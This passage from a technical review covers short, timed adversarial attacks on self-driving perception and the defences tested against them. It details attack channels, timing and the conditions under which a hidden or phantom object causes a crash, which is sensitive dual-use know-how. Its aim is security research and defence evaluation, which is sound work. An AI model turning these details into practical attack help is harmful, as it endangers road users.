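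They did not show the cars any false signs, so we can only infer that a car that accepted one would keep it in memory as long as a real sign. They ran the tests at 5 miles an hour in an empty car park and judged success by the dashboard display, so the tests don't show whether a car would brake for a remembered sign.

### Flashing lights that interrupt detection

Flashing emergency lights can make a detector repeatedly lose a car, even without an attacker. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with flashing lights through the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including that of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public object detectors on the footage. In a Tesla recording with the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three detectors' scores fell below 0.4.

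In a recording from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor measured the same rhythm in the lights. Each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, or about 15 frames at 20 frames a second. A car on a motorway at 25 metres a second travels 19 metres in that time. The lights act like a periodic attack schedule, with some frames in each cycle much worse than others.

The type of light had a large effect on detection scores. One detector scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames with red and blue lights, but above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights alone. Darkness also lowered the scores. In a series of phone recordings, the lowest score was 0.59 in the dark and 0.95 in bright light.

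Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to one of the detectors, found the same swings, and concluded that tracking doesn't solve the problem. That conclusion may be too strong, because they plotted confidence scores, which don't show whether the car stayed on the tracker's list. A tracker that keeps lost objects for two seconds could keep the car listed through a gap of less than one second. A better test would have measured how often the car disappeared from the list and for how long.

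The study began with 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators have named driver distraction as a primary cause. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so they can only suggest that flashing lights may have contributed. The US road safety agency NHTSA told them it knew of systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This supports the idea that real systems have the problem, but not that a drop in the detector's confidence causes it.

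An attacker could also switch on such lights deliberately. Feldman and colleagues describe this possibility, but they tested recordings, not a car driving itself.

### A test schedule matched to the attack equipment

Emergency lights flash at their own rate, but researchers who test an attack have to decide when it starts and stops. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) based this decision on what attack equipment can do. ATLAS is a set of lidar recordings altered to simulate a roadside attacker who uses laser light either to add a false car to the scan or to remove the points reflected by a real one. The original recordings come from Waymo and contain ten scans a second.

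Each recording alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 in which the attacker is active:

sᵢ = 1 if ⌊i / 32⌋ is odd, and 0 otherwise

*i* is the number of the scan, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Zhang and colleagues made each block 3.2 seconds long because existing equipment can keep up an attack for several seconds and the detectors they tested keep at most 32 scans in memory. One attacked block can therefore fill even the longest memory with false data, and the next clean block can empty it.

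The schedule also accounts for attack hardware missing some of the victim's laser pulses, which it must detect before it can respond. In the removal tests, ATLAS therefore leaves some scans in an attacked block unaltered. The probability that a scan is left unaltered depends on the distance to the target and comes from earlier experiments with real hardware.

A typical recording has just under 200 scans, and almost half of them (96) fall in attacked blocks, so ATLAS doesn't test sparse attacks. But the transitions between blocks show how a single altered scan affects a clean memory, and what an altered memory does when the current scan is clean. The test with the repainted traffic cone left out the second case.

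The table gives approximate results for a detector that uses four scans, when the attack removes a car from a 40-degree sector of the scan.

| Current scan | Three earlier scans | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0% |
| Altered | Clean | 47% |
| Clean | Altered | 15% |
| Altered | Altered | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors rely mostly on the current scan. This is true once the attack stops, when its effect carries over only weakly in these detectors. A single clean scan, a tenth of a second later, cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 15%. For a detector with a 32-scan memory, the rate falls from about 85% to 10%, even though 31 of the 32 scans are still from the attack.

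While the attack continues, however, altering the earlier scans as well as the current one raises the success rate from 47% to 90%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Clean earlier scans partly protect a detector from an altered one, as clean earlier frames did in the camera tests with BEVDepth and BEVDet.

As with sign memory, information from earlier scans made it easier to add a false car and harder to hide a real one. In the strongest test with a false car at a fixed place on the road, the attack's success rate was 32% against the single-scan version of one detector and 45% against its four-scan version. When the attack removed a real car from a 60-degree sector, the rate fell from 77% with one scan to 59% with four.

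The cause may instead be how the detectors are trained. Developers often train lidar detectors on scans with extra cars pasted in, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this teaches the better detectors to accept false ones. They added a new kind of memory to a detector that had none. This made removal attacks less successful and, in most tests, made false cars slightly more successful. They take this as support for the training explanation, but training the same detector without pasted cars would have tested it more directly.

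The assumptions in ATLAS come from experiments with real hardware, but the attacks are simulated and no vehicle reacts to them. A removal attack counts as successful if no detected box overlaps the real car's box by at least 70%, so a car can count as hidden even if the detector finds it slightly out of place.

### A fixed pattern that seems to move

Whereas ATLAS switches its attack on and off, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed pattern that causes a changing error. The researchers calculated a camouflage for the body of a car and digitally added it to nuScenes recordings. The camera's viewing angle changes as the camera car moves, and the researchers designed the pattern so that the camouflaged car's detected position shifts a little further towards the camera car's path in each of three frames.

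Averaged over three detectors, the position error was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. Although half a metre is a small error for a car in the next lane, the prediction software calculates from the growing error that the car is moving sideways, and its predicted path was wrong by about 3 metres on average. Two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software then braked hard in 55% and 62% of the scenes.

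Like tracker hijacking, this attack works by creating a false speed, but nobody has to alter each frame differently because the movement of the two cars produces the differences between frames. The attacker therefore can't control the timing and depends on suitable traffic. Without a step that selected scenes with a large change in viewing angle, the final error for one detector fell from 0.68 to 0.48 metres.

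The paper's highest success rate, 87.5%, means the attack worked in seven of eight scenes, and the researchers designed the camouflage on those same eight scenes. On new scenes, the highest rate was 66.7%. A pattern designed for one detector hardly worked on another, with a final error of at most 0.13 metres, so an attacker would need to know the victim's detector well. The researchers did not paint a real car or make one brake.

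### How an attack reaches the camera

A screen can show an image for a fraction of a second, but it shows the same image to every car in view. A projection also needs a suitable surface, and sunlight washes it out.

Attackers outside the car also don't know exactly what its cameras record. Sun, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, address this with a roadside sensor that watches the approaching car. A small network estimates how a traffic sign looks from the car's position, and a learned policy adjusts a laser beam on the sign as the view changes. They tested the attack on sign recognition, using images from CARLA and real roads. They did not test whether a car would act on a misread sign.

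Sound and electromagnetic interference act on the sensor itself, but the driving results for both come from simulated blur and coloured strips in CARLA. For lidar, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which electromagnetic interference added 16,000 false points. None of these results shows that an attacker could disrupt a few chosen frames from a moving car's sensors.

Patches that change on demand fall between a screen and a printed sticker. Ju and colleagues list two attacks on trackers that use such patches, AttrackZone and ControlLoc. AttrackZone projects its pattern, so it has the same limits as other projections.

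| Channel | What the attacker needs | Control over timing | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen or projection | A surface or screen in the camera's view | Fractions of a second | A Tesla stopped for a half-second sign, and another braked for a lasting projection |
| Printed sign or sticker | A place the car will pass | None once in place | Stickers hid a stop sign from one of four commercial cars |
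| Laser on a sign | A view of both the car and the sign | Adjusts as the car approaches | Wrong sign recognition on simulated and real images |
| Laser aimed at lidar | A line of sight to the scanner | Several seconds, with some missed scans | Hardware tests removed real vehicles from scans |
| Sound on a stabiliser | A sound source that can disturb the camera | Not shown for chosen frames while driving | Crashes in simulation with blurred images |
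| Electromagnetic interference | A source that can disturb the sensor | Not shown for chosen frames while driving | False lidar points, and simulated driving with distorted images |
| Patch that changes on demand | A display or projection in the camera's view | Can change during the attack | Tracker hijacking with physical patterns |
| Access to vehicle data | A way into the camera's data path or the vehicle's network | Single frames in principle | A test vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs under continuous attack |

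The last result in the table comes from the attack on Dolphins described earlier.

No channel in the table combines a real vehicle, a precisely timed attack on a few frames and a measured crash rate. The stop sign on the billboard comes closest. It appeared for half a second and a production car acted on it, but the attack did not need precise timing, because the researchers could show the sign whenever the car was close enough to see it.

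A wrong action by the software also doesn't always cause a crash. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023), which tested an attack on driver assistance in a simulator, stresses that human drivers and basic safety features such as automatic emergency braking can prevent harm. These safeguards help more when the software misses an obstacle than when it stops for a false one. During a false stop, the braking itself is the danger, and a driver behind may have to react before the person in the stopped car understands what has happened.

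### Malicious use on public roads

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. They suggested that the risk of being identified had deterred attackers. The later studies of phantom advertisements, traffic signs and emergency lights don't report a confirmed case either, although none of them was designed to find one. The 16 Tesla crashes described in PaniCar involved real emergency vehicles and no known attacker.

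This absence is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, because a phantom on a screen leaves no physical trace and a car that brakes for no visible reason appears to have a software fault. Unless the car saves its camera footage, investigators may be unable to tell an attack from a fault. Companies may not receive many reports from researchers either. When Feldman and colleagues told Tesla about the effect of flashing lights, the company thanked them but replied that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws.

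## Tests of defences against brief attacks

A car that recognised an altered frame as it arrived could ignore the frame or slow down before any harm was done. Researchers have tested such detectors, as well as image filters, special training and safety controllers, but few of these tests involve attacks on only a few frames.

### Why a sudden change is easier to detect than a gradual one

A consistency check compares two sources of information that should agree, such as successive frames from one camera, two cameras with overlapping views, or a camera and a lidar.

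Comparing successive frames works best against abrupt changes. An oncoming car at 15 metres a second comes 0.75 metres closer between frames at 20 frames a second. If an attacker makes it appear 2 metres too far away in one frame, it seems to jump back by 1.25 metres, as if it were reversing at 25 metres a second. A limit on plausible speeds would catch this. If the attacker adds the same 2 metres gradually over 20 frames, the car seems to approach at 13 metres a second, which is plausible.

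A one-frame attack creates two jumps, one when the altered frame arrives and one when the clean video returns. In the middle of a long attack, successive frames may be consistent because the attacker has altered all of them.

Defences that compare cameras, sensors or successive frames all have gaps. Two cameras can check each other only where their views overlap, and a stop sign on a billboard looks the same to both. Lidar can reveal that a projected pedestrian isn't a solid object, but it can't check the colour of a traffic light. Real scenes also change abruptly, for example when a car leaves a tunnel or a child runs out from behind a van, so a check can't treat every sudden change as an attack.

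### The AD² detector

Sahu and colleagues built a detector called AD² for the three kinds of attack they had used on Transfuser and Interfuser: blur, coloured distortion and faint patterns that create false objects. AD² runs alongside the driving software and needs only the camera images. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A transformer, which is a network that relates the parts of its input to each other, then compares the left, centre and right cameras, and a second transformer compares the current frame with the previous one. AD² then labels the current frame as clean or as one of the three attacks.

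The researchers trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of successive frames from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. The pairs included attacks that were just starting, were continuing or had just ended. AD² labelled every test pair correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per pair, far less than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

This perfect score covers only the kinds of attack that AD² had learned in training. Sahu and colleagues also tried to separate altered images from clean ones using a method that had not learned what the attacks look like. It partly separated the blurred images, but the other two kinds remained mixed in with the clean images. The score also does not show how much comparing frames contributes to detection. The comparison may be unnecessary for blur, since a simple measure of sharpness also found every blurred image.

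The tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would take very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which would be difficult to produce amid background interference. This argument is reasonable for blur and coloured distortion but weaker for false objects, because an attacker who can edit the digital image could account for AD² when calculating the perturbation.

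Sahu and colleagues tested AD²'s labels on recorded images. They left the car's response to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller, for future work, so AD² hasn't yet prevented a crash, even in simulation.

### Checking whether an object moves as it should

An older approach checks the results of perception instead of the images. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which looks for mislabelled objects. A recurrent network infers what an object is from the position and size of its bounding box over time. If the answer differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, an object labelled as a person is probably a car if its box is wide and it crosses a junction at the speed of traffic.

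Man and colleagues digitally added patches to cars in Berkeley Deep Drive videos to make a detector label them as people. The defence, PercepGuard, caught at least 99.6% of the successful attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Attackers who knew its internal parameters also tried to make the detector's box around the car change shape and move like a box around a person. With the largest patch, this lowered PercepGuard's detection rate to 86%.

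The researchers then gave PercepGuard two more inputs, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, and tested it in CARLA. The attackers in these tests knew the defence.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The rise from 86% to 99% may not come entirely from the speed data, because the first figure is for real video with five classes of object and the second is for simulated images with three. In a test with real equipment, the researchers used a monitor or projector to show patches on a moving vehicle, and PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

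PercepGuard is poorly suited to brief attacks. Man and colleagues assume that an attacker must cause the wrong label in several consecutive frames. They found that PercepGuard needs about five frames to classify an object's movement, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, an object's box moves only a sixth as far between frames, so five frames may reveal much less about its movement. PercepGuard also can't help if the oncoming car disappears from the list of detected objects, because there is no box to check.

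Later defences check more than an object's bounding box. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object through its estimated components. Attackers who knew about this defence needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. This is an obstacle for an attacker who relies on faint changes, but probably less of one for an attacker with a bright screen. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect wrong labels, and is meant to run fast enough for a moving car.

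*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a detector for "ghosts", false images that an attacker creates in a camera with a projector. The detector uses consistency over time and space to discard false alarms. In the worst case, its equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one setting it missed 5% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of clean cases.

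### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames would therefore raise 72 false alarms an hour. If a car faced one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector would raise 72,000 false alarms for each attack.

AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean test pairs, but that is too few pairs to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. The true rate could still be as high as 0.17% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), or about 120 false alarms an hour. Ruling out a rate above one an hour would take about 216,000 independent clean frames without a false alarm. CyberDet, an older detector in the same comparison, mislabelled 2.5% of the clean pairs, which would be 1,800 false alarms an hour.

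PercepGuard's false-alarm rate was 5% on real video and 8% in CARLA, counted per object instead of per frame. The Berkeley videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, which is about two new objects a second. If the 5% rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

Requiring several alarms in a row is less effective when false alarms cluster, as they can when glare or dirt on a lens affects many frames in succession. If false alarms in different frames were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce two in a row about once in 14 hours and three in a row about once in 14,000 hours. If each false alarm instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 72 false alarms an hour would form 36 runs, and nine of those would last at least three frames. A car that required three alarms in a row would therefore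 still react to false alarms nine times an hour.

The rule also misses any attack on one or two frames, and it never responds to an attack on every 4th or 11th frame, because the altered frames are never consecutive. A rule that requires two alarms within 20 frames could catch both of the spaced attacks. Independent false alarms would trigger it about 1.4 times an hour, and it would still miss a single altered frame.

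The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm. Saving the video for investigators has almost no drawback, and ignoring one frame leaves the car without new information for 0.05 seconds. Stopping 72 times an hour would be dangerous. Stopping after each alarm would also make the car easier to attack, since attackers could stop it by triggering the detector instead of fooling the driving software.

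### Filtering every image

A filter processes every image in the same way, so it doesn't have to decide which ones an attacker has altered. In ARB4WM, the study of Dreamer agents in robot control, Zhang and colleagues tested three filters on eight tasks: JPEG compression, random noise, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They measured how much of the lost performance each filter restored:

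recovery = (score with filter − score under attack) / (clean score − score under attack)

If an attack lowers a score from 900 to 400 and a filter raises it to 600, the recovery is 0.4.

JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance when the attacker calculated the perturbation without accounting for the filter, but neither restored it fully. Their benefit shrank when the attacker accounted for the filter. The benefit of random noise shrank less, mainly because it was small to begin with, and in some cases the noise lowered the score further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the filters removes the underlying vulnerability.

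Filtering helped most when a robot had to slide a plate and least when an agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The plate and table remain recognisable after compression, but a filter can blur the thin pole, and the agent has little time to correct a mistake. Driving probably involves both situations. A truck ahead would remain recognisable after heavy compression, but a distant traffic light might cover only a few pixels and could be blurred.

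The recovery scores are averages across types and strengths of attack, so they don't show whether filtering works better when the attacker alters only a few frames.

### Limiting what stays in memory

Using several frames can itself be a defence. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that recurrent policies limit the effect of a perturbation in a single frame because they base each decision on a sequence. This fits the earlier results in which clean past frames partly protected camera and lidar detectors. A good defence would keep that protection while limiting how much any one frame can change the model's memory.

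One simple defence takes the median of the last three measurements, so a single false value has little effect, however large it is. But a real change registers one frame late, and an attacker who alters two of the three frames can still control the result.

A tracker's gate rejects outlying measurements without this constant delay, but it can also reject a real car. Suppose a car disappears from the camera's view just as it starts to brake at 7.6 metres per second squared. After about 0.6 seconds, the car is 1.3 metres from its predicted position, which was the limit in the earlier example. Unless the gate has widened, the tracker rejects the car when it reappears, and a new track has to be created.

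A lower gain reduces the influence of every measurement, true or false. Accepting new objects more slowly keeps out brief phantoms but also delays the reaction to a real pedestrian. To keep out a phantom that lasts half a second, like the stop sign on the billboard, the software would have to wait more than half a second before accepting any new object. At 8 metres a second, the car travels 4 metres in half a second, almost its stopping distance of 4.2 metres.

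The table gives the approximate penalty of each defence for a car that receives 20 frames a second and travels at 8 metres a second. The figures for a reset are the time until the memory is full again. During that time, the car still receives images but has less history to interpret them with.

| Defence | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the last three measurements | 0.05 seconds | 0.4 metres |
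| Six detections before accepting an object, instead of two | 0.2 seconds | 1.6 metres |
| Gain of 0.1 instead of 0.3, until half of a real change registers | 0.25 seconds | 2 metres |
| Gate that rejects a real car, until six new detections | 0.3 seconds | 2.4 metres |
| Reset of a four-frame window, ten frames a second | 0.4 seconds | 3.2 metres |
| Reset of a four-frame window, two frames a second | 2 seconds | 16 metres |

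A memory reset is the most drastic of these measures. It removes the altered frame, but also the record of a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van. If false alarms triggered 72 resets an hour and the memory took two seconds to refill after each, it would be incomplete 4% of the time. An attacker who could trigger a reset every two seconds could keep the memory from ever filling.

The lidar results from ATLAS suggest that a reset may also bring little benefit. Altered earlier scans did little harm once the current scan was clean, so a reset would have had little to undo. While the attack continued, clean earlier scans roughly halved its success rate, and a reset triggered by the first altered scan would discard them. Removing only the suspicious scan would be safer, if a detector could identify it reliably.

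These results come from one lidar detector with a four-scan window, and a recurrent camera system might benefit more from a reset. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this in ARB4WM, but they did not include memory resets among their defences.

### Training against timed attacks

Adversarial training exposes driving software to attacks while it is learning. At each step of a simulated drive, an adversary may alter the input, and the software earns its reward only if it drives well anyway. An adversary with a small attack budget has reason to save its attacks for critical moments. The software then gets more practice at handling attacks at junctions and less on empty roads, where an error would do little harm. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* bases its training method on this idea.

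The protection from this kind of training depends on how well the adversary is trained. Software that has learned to resist only a badly trained adversary, like the unguided one in the left-turn tests, could look safe and still be vulnerable.

The CARLA results for DARRL suggest that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. A test of adversarial training therefore needs attacks that were not used in training, including attacks at different times and by different methods.

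### Guarantees for a total perturbation

A failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail too. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible attack within a stated limit. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed one that suits timed attacks because it limits the total perturbation over a whole run:

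√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ B

Here ‖δₜ‖ is the size of the change at step *t*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. B limits the total size of the perturbation, while Γ limits the number of altered steps. The attacker may observe everything that has happened so far, wait for a critical moment and use the whole budget on a single frame.

Earlier certificates guaranteed each action separately, so they gave no useful guarantee for the whole run if the attacker could change even one action. Kumar and colleagues instead guarantee the final result while allowing some actions to change.

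Their agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. A small perturbation then makes little difference to the range of inputs that the agent might receive. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* without an attack, then under any permitted attack it succeeds with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, the guarantee is 91% when B equals σ, 63% when B is twice σ and 25% when it is three times σ. More noise allows a larger perturbation but also makes the task harder, which lowers *p*.

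The proof shows that no permitted attack lowers the guarantee more than spending the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. The formula therefore holds no matter when the attack occurs. It can be very pessimistic for a particular task, because it must also cover situations where one early error decides the entire outcome.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on small tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, and playing the Atari games Pong and Freeway, with greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. Each certificate required 10,000 runs. In pole balancing and Pong, the guaranteed average result was better than that of undefended agents under an actual attack. The guarantee also covers carry-over in the agent's frame buffer, because an altered frame stays altered each time the agent reuses it.

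The Pong result applies to a single round of about 100 steps, or five seconds of video at 20 frames a second. Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates do not scale to a full game. This is a serious limitation for driving, where one trip can take many thousands of steps.

The guarantees also cover only tiny perturbations. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to prefer their best action by a wider margin, which increased the guaranteed result by up to a factor of two. In Pong, the clearest improvements were for total budgets between about 11 and 64 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. A budget of 64, spread evenly over one image, changes each pixel by less than one colour level, and turning a single black pixel white would take a total budget of 255. A sticker or a projected pedestrian would therefore change the image far more than these guarantees allow.

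One CAMP task was motorway driving, but the agent received data on the movement of nearby cars rather than images. Wang and colleagues note that guaranteed results fall rapidly towards zero as the permitted perturbation grows.

Even a successful certificate could allow many crashes. If software completed 10,000 simulated drives without a crash, its true success rate would be at least 99.97% (with 95% confidence). With B equal to σ, the formula would guarantee only that the software crashes in at most about one drive in 130. Collecting this evidence on a route that takes 4.7 minutes, like the one in the Transfuser tests, would require about 780 hours of simulated driving.

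Other certificates give different guarantees. *CROP* (2021) can guarantee either that an individual action stays the same or that the total reward stays above some level. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of total budget as Kumar and colleagues and simplifies the problem by assuming the attacker uses it at the start.

A guarantee against one altered frame is not enough for systems with memory. *RNN-Guard* (2023) points out that a recurrent network can resist every attack on a single frame and still fail when an attacker alters several frames. The tracker with a gate in the earlier example behaved this way.

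*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) bounds how far an error can spread through the memory of recurrent networks that adjust how quickly they forget. When the sequences became 500 times longer, the largest effect attacks could produce per unit of perturbation grew by a factor of only 1.4 to 7.3. No attack exceeded the bound, but the version that can be calculated without input data was far above any effect the attacks produced. With a bound this loose, a network could appear unsafe even if its errors fade quickly. The bound also does not account for whether the car has room to recover.

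In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained agents to be cautious, which meant avoiding results that vary widely even if the average was somewhat worse. Moderate caution generally raised the guaranteed result, but too much lowered it, in tasks that involved landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. In the repair task, for example, an agent that repairs early is less likely to miss a failing machine when its readings are wrong, but a very cautious one wastes money repairing machines that still work.

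### Safety controllers and slow driving

A safety controller can intervene after the driving software makes a mistake. Schott and colleagues describe "safety shields", which block an unsafe action and replace it with a safe one. For a shield to work, engineers must define the dangers in advance, and the car must be able to measure them.

The evidence for Interfuser's controller, which limits the car's speed, is mostly indirect. Interfuser had far fewer collisions than Transfuser under attack, but the only test with and without the controller involved no attacks. In that test, the car committed fewer violations with the controller but completed less of the route.

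The controller can't correct errors in its input. If an altered frame removes an oncoming car from the object map, the controller won't brake for it. A shield that measured the distance to obstacles with lidar alone would keep working during an attack on the cameras, but it couldn't help with traffic lights.

Some of the protection may come from driving slowly. A car that brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared stops in 2.4 metres from 6 metres a second, compared with 4.2 metres from 8 metres a second. It also travels 0.3 metres during each altered frame at the lower speed, compared with 0.4 at the higher. Limiting Transfuser to Interfuser's speed would show how much of the difference in collisions is due to speed.

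But Interfuser drove so slowly that it ran out of time even without an attack. On a real road, its unnecessary stops would also hold up traffic. A controller that brakes for every uncertain object makes attacks with false objects more effective. In the left turn, it would also have to detect when stopping is no longer safe.

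## What a threat model for driving video has to state

Carmakers can't test a defence properly until they decide which attacker it has to stop. A threat model describes that attacker's aim, knowledge, access and limits. For example, the attacker might want to cause a collision, know the make of car but not its software, and be able to show images at the roadside but not touch the car.

Fan and colleagues' threat model for the left turn limits the attacker only by the size of each change and to at most Γ attacks per drive. For video, a limit on the number of attacks leaves out most of what determines whether an attack is possible.

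### Why a number of frames is not enough

Suppose a threat model allows three altered steps, and each one hides the oncoming car from a car turning left at 8 metres a second. If the steps are consecutive frames at 20 frames a second, the turning car travels 1.2 metres before the next clean frame. If the altered frames are a second apart, it travels 0.4 metres during each one and receives 19 clean frames between them. If each step lasts a full second, as it does by default in SUMO, the car can travel 24 metres, which probably covers the whole turn.

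A usable limit therefore also gives the length of a step, the longest burst and the shortest gap between bursts. De Persis and Tesi's guarantee for interrupted data similarly limits both how often interruptions start and how long they last in total.

The threat model also has to state whether frames are counted at the camera or at the model's input. Alpamayo 1 uses 10 images a second from each camera, so if a camera records 20 a second, only one or two of three consecutive altered frames reach the model.

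### Timing, observation and failed attempts

An attacker who wants to alter particular frames has to synchronise with the camera. Software in the camera's data path can select a frame as it passes, but someone outside the car doesn't know when the camera records each image.

The attacker also has to know when to attack. Fan and colleagues' adversary receives the agent's exact observations and next action. A bystander can estimate the car's speed and position but can't tell whether the software has already decided to brake. In the left turn, hiding the oncoming car for three frames causes a crash only if the turning car has less than 1.2 metres of braking margin left. An attacker who misjudges that margin by more than a metre may fail to cause a crash.

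Some attacks will fail even at the right moment. Fan and colleagues found that collision rates rose when they allowed more attacks per drive during testing. They explain that a perturbation doesn't always produce the intended action, so the adversary needs further attacks to correct the result. Part of an attack budget is therefore used for retries.

A threat model also has to state whether failures occur together. Suppose each altered frame works 80% of the time and the software accepts an object after two detections in three frames. If the frames fail independently, the attack works about 90% of the time. If a single cause, such as sunlight on a screen, spoils all three frames at once, it works 80% of the time.

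### Whether an attacker can alter frames in time

Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, measured how long it takes to remove pedestrians from video. Their program finds each pedestrian with an object detector and covers the area with background from an earlier frame in which nobody stood there. In the most successful setup, the detector missed every pedestrian in 94% of the attacked frames.

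On an Nvidia A100, a processor built for data centres, the average time per frame ranged from 0.074 to 0.172 seconds, depending on the detector and the image size. At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, so even the fastest setup falls behind. The table shows how late three consecutive frames would be if the program finished each one before starting the next.

| Time per frame | Delay of frame 1 | Delay of frame 2 | Delay of frame 3 | Distance travelled during the last delay, at 8 metres a second |
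|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.074 seconds | 0.074 seconds | 0.098 seconds | 0.122 seconds | 1.0 metres |
| 0.172 seconds | 0.172 seconds | 0.294 seconds | 0.416 seconds | 3.3 metres |

An attacker could stop the delay from growing by finding the pedestrians in one frame while replacing those in the previous frame. In the fastest setup, finding them took 0.036 seconds and replacing them took 0.038, so each stage would finish before the next frame arrived. Every altered frame would still arrive 0.074 seconds late, and a check on arrival times might detect the delay.

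Hasan and colleagues call 0.1 to 0.2 seconds "near real time", which is reasonable for their target. That target is a fixed camera that watches a junction so that roadside equipment can warn approaching vehicles. They assume the attacker already has access to the video stream or the computer that processes it. The method also requires the camera to stay still, because it takes the replacement background from the same place in an earlier image. In video from a moving car, the background shifts from frame to frame, so the method would need another step to realign it.

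The measured times also exclude some of the work of a live attack. The researchers processed 191 stored frames, sampled two seconds apart, and did not time the delivery of altered frames to a victim. They report average times, but an attacker with only three frames to attack also needs to know the longest times.

Other methods need much less computing during the drive. An attacker can calculate some perturbations in advance, and replaying an old frame requires no new image. A threat model should therefore state how long the particular attack takes to compute and what hardware the attacker would have.

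### The same three frames from inside and outside the car

Suppose the turning car has just passed the last point where it could stop before the oncoming lane. An attacker shows its cameras a false pedestrian for three frames, or 0.15 seconds, hoping it will stop in front of oncoming traffic. The attacker could work through the car's internal network or use a screen beside the road.

| | Network access | Roadside screen |
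|---|---|---|
| Choice of frames | Can select three exact frames | Can choose only when the image appears |
| View of the situation | Sees the camera images and perhaps the car's planned path | Sees both cars from outside |
| Work during the attack | Has to fit the pedestrian into each new image | Only has to switch the image on and off |
| Likely causes of failure | Late frames or a consistency check | Sunlight, a poor viewing angle or bad timing |
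| Vehicles exposed | One | Every vehicle in view of the screen |

The roadside attacker might not alter exactly three frames. If the camera exposes each image for 0.01 seconds, a display lasting 0.15 seconds covers three full exposures 80% of the time. Otherwise, it covers two full exposures and parts of two others. If the driving model uses only two frames a second, the display has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame the model uses. The network attacker could wait for a frame that the model uses.

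The roadside attacker also has to react quickly. The car takes about half a second to cover the 4.2 metres from its last braking point to the oncoming lane. If the attacker needs 0.2 seconds to recognise the moment and switch on the image, the car has covered 1.6 metres by then.

Even a perfectly timed attack might achieve little. Three frames of full braking slow the car from 8 to 6.9 metres a second, but stopping it takes about 21 frames. The attack can stop the car only if the software keeps braking after the false pedestrian disappears, for instance because a tracker still lists the pedestrian. The threat model therefore has to state what information the software keeps from earlier frames, as well as what the attacker can do.

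A limit of three frames doesn't suit either attacker well. Someone with a screen would find it easier to show the image for half a second, as in the billboard test. Someone inside the network could alter hundreds of frames and would stop at three only if a longer attack were more likely to be noticed. A study that sets a small budget should explain what prevents the attacker from exceeding it.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

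Every experiment needs a baseline of the same drives without an attack. If the attack equipment delays the video, researchers also need drives with the delay but no altered images. Otherwise they might blame the altered images for crashes that the delay caused.

To test whether timing matters, attacks at chosen moments should be compared with attacks at random moments that match them in number, burst length, perturbation limit and target, such as hard acceleration. Random moments from a long drive will mostly fall on quiet stretches of road, so almost any sensible timing rule would beat them. A harder comparison would use random moments from when the car is crossing a junction.

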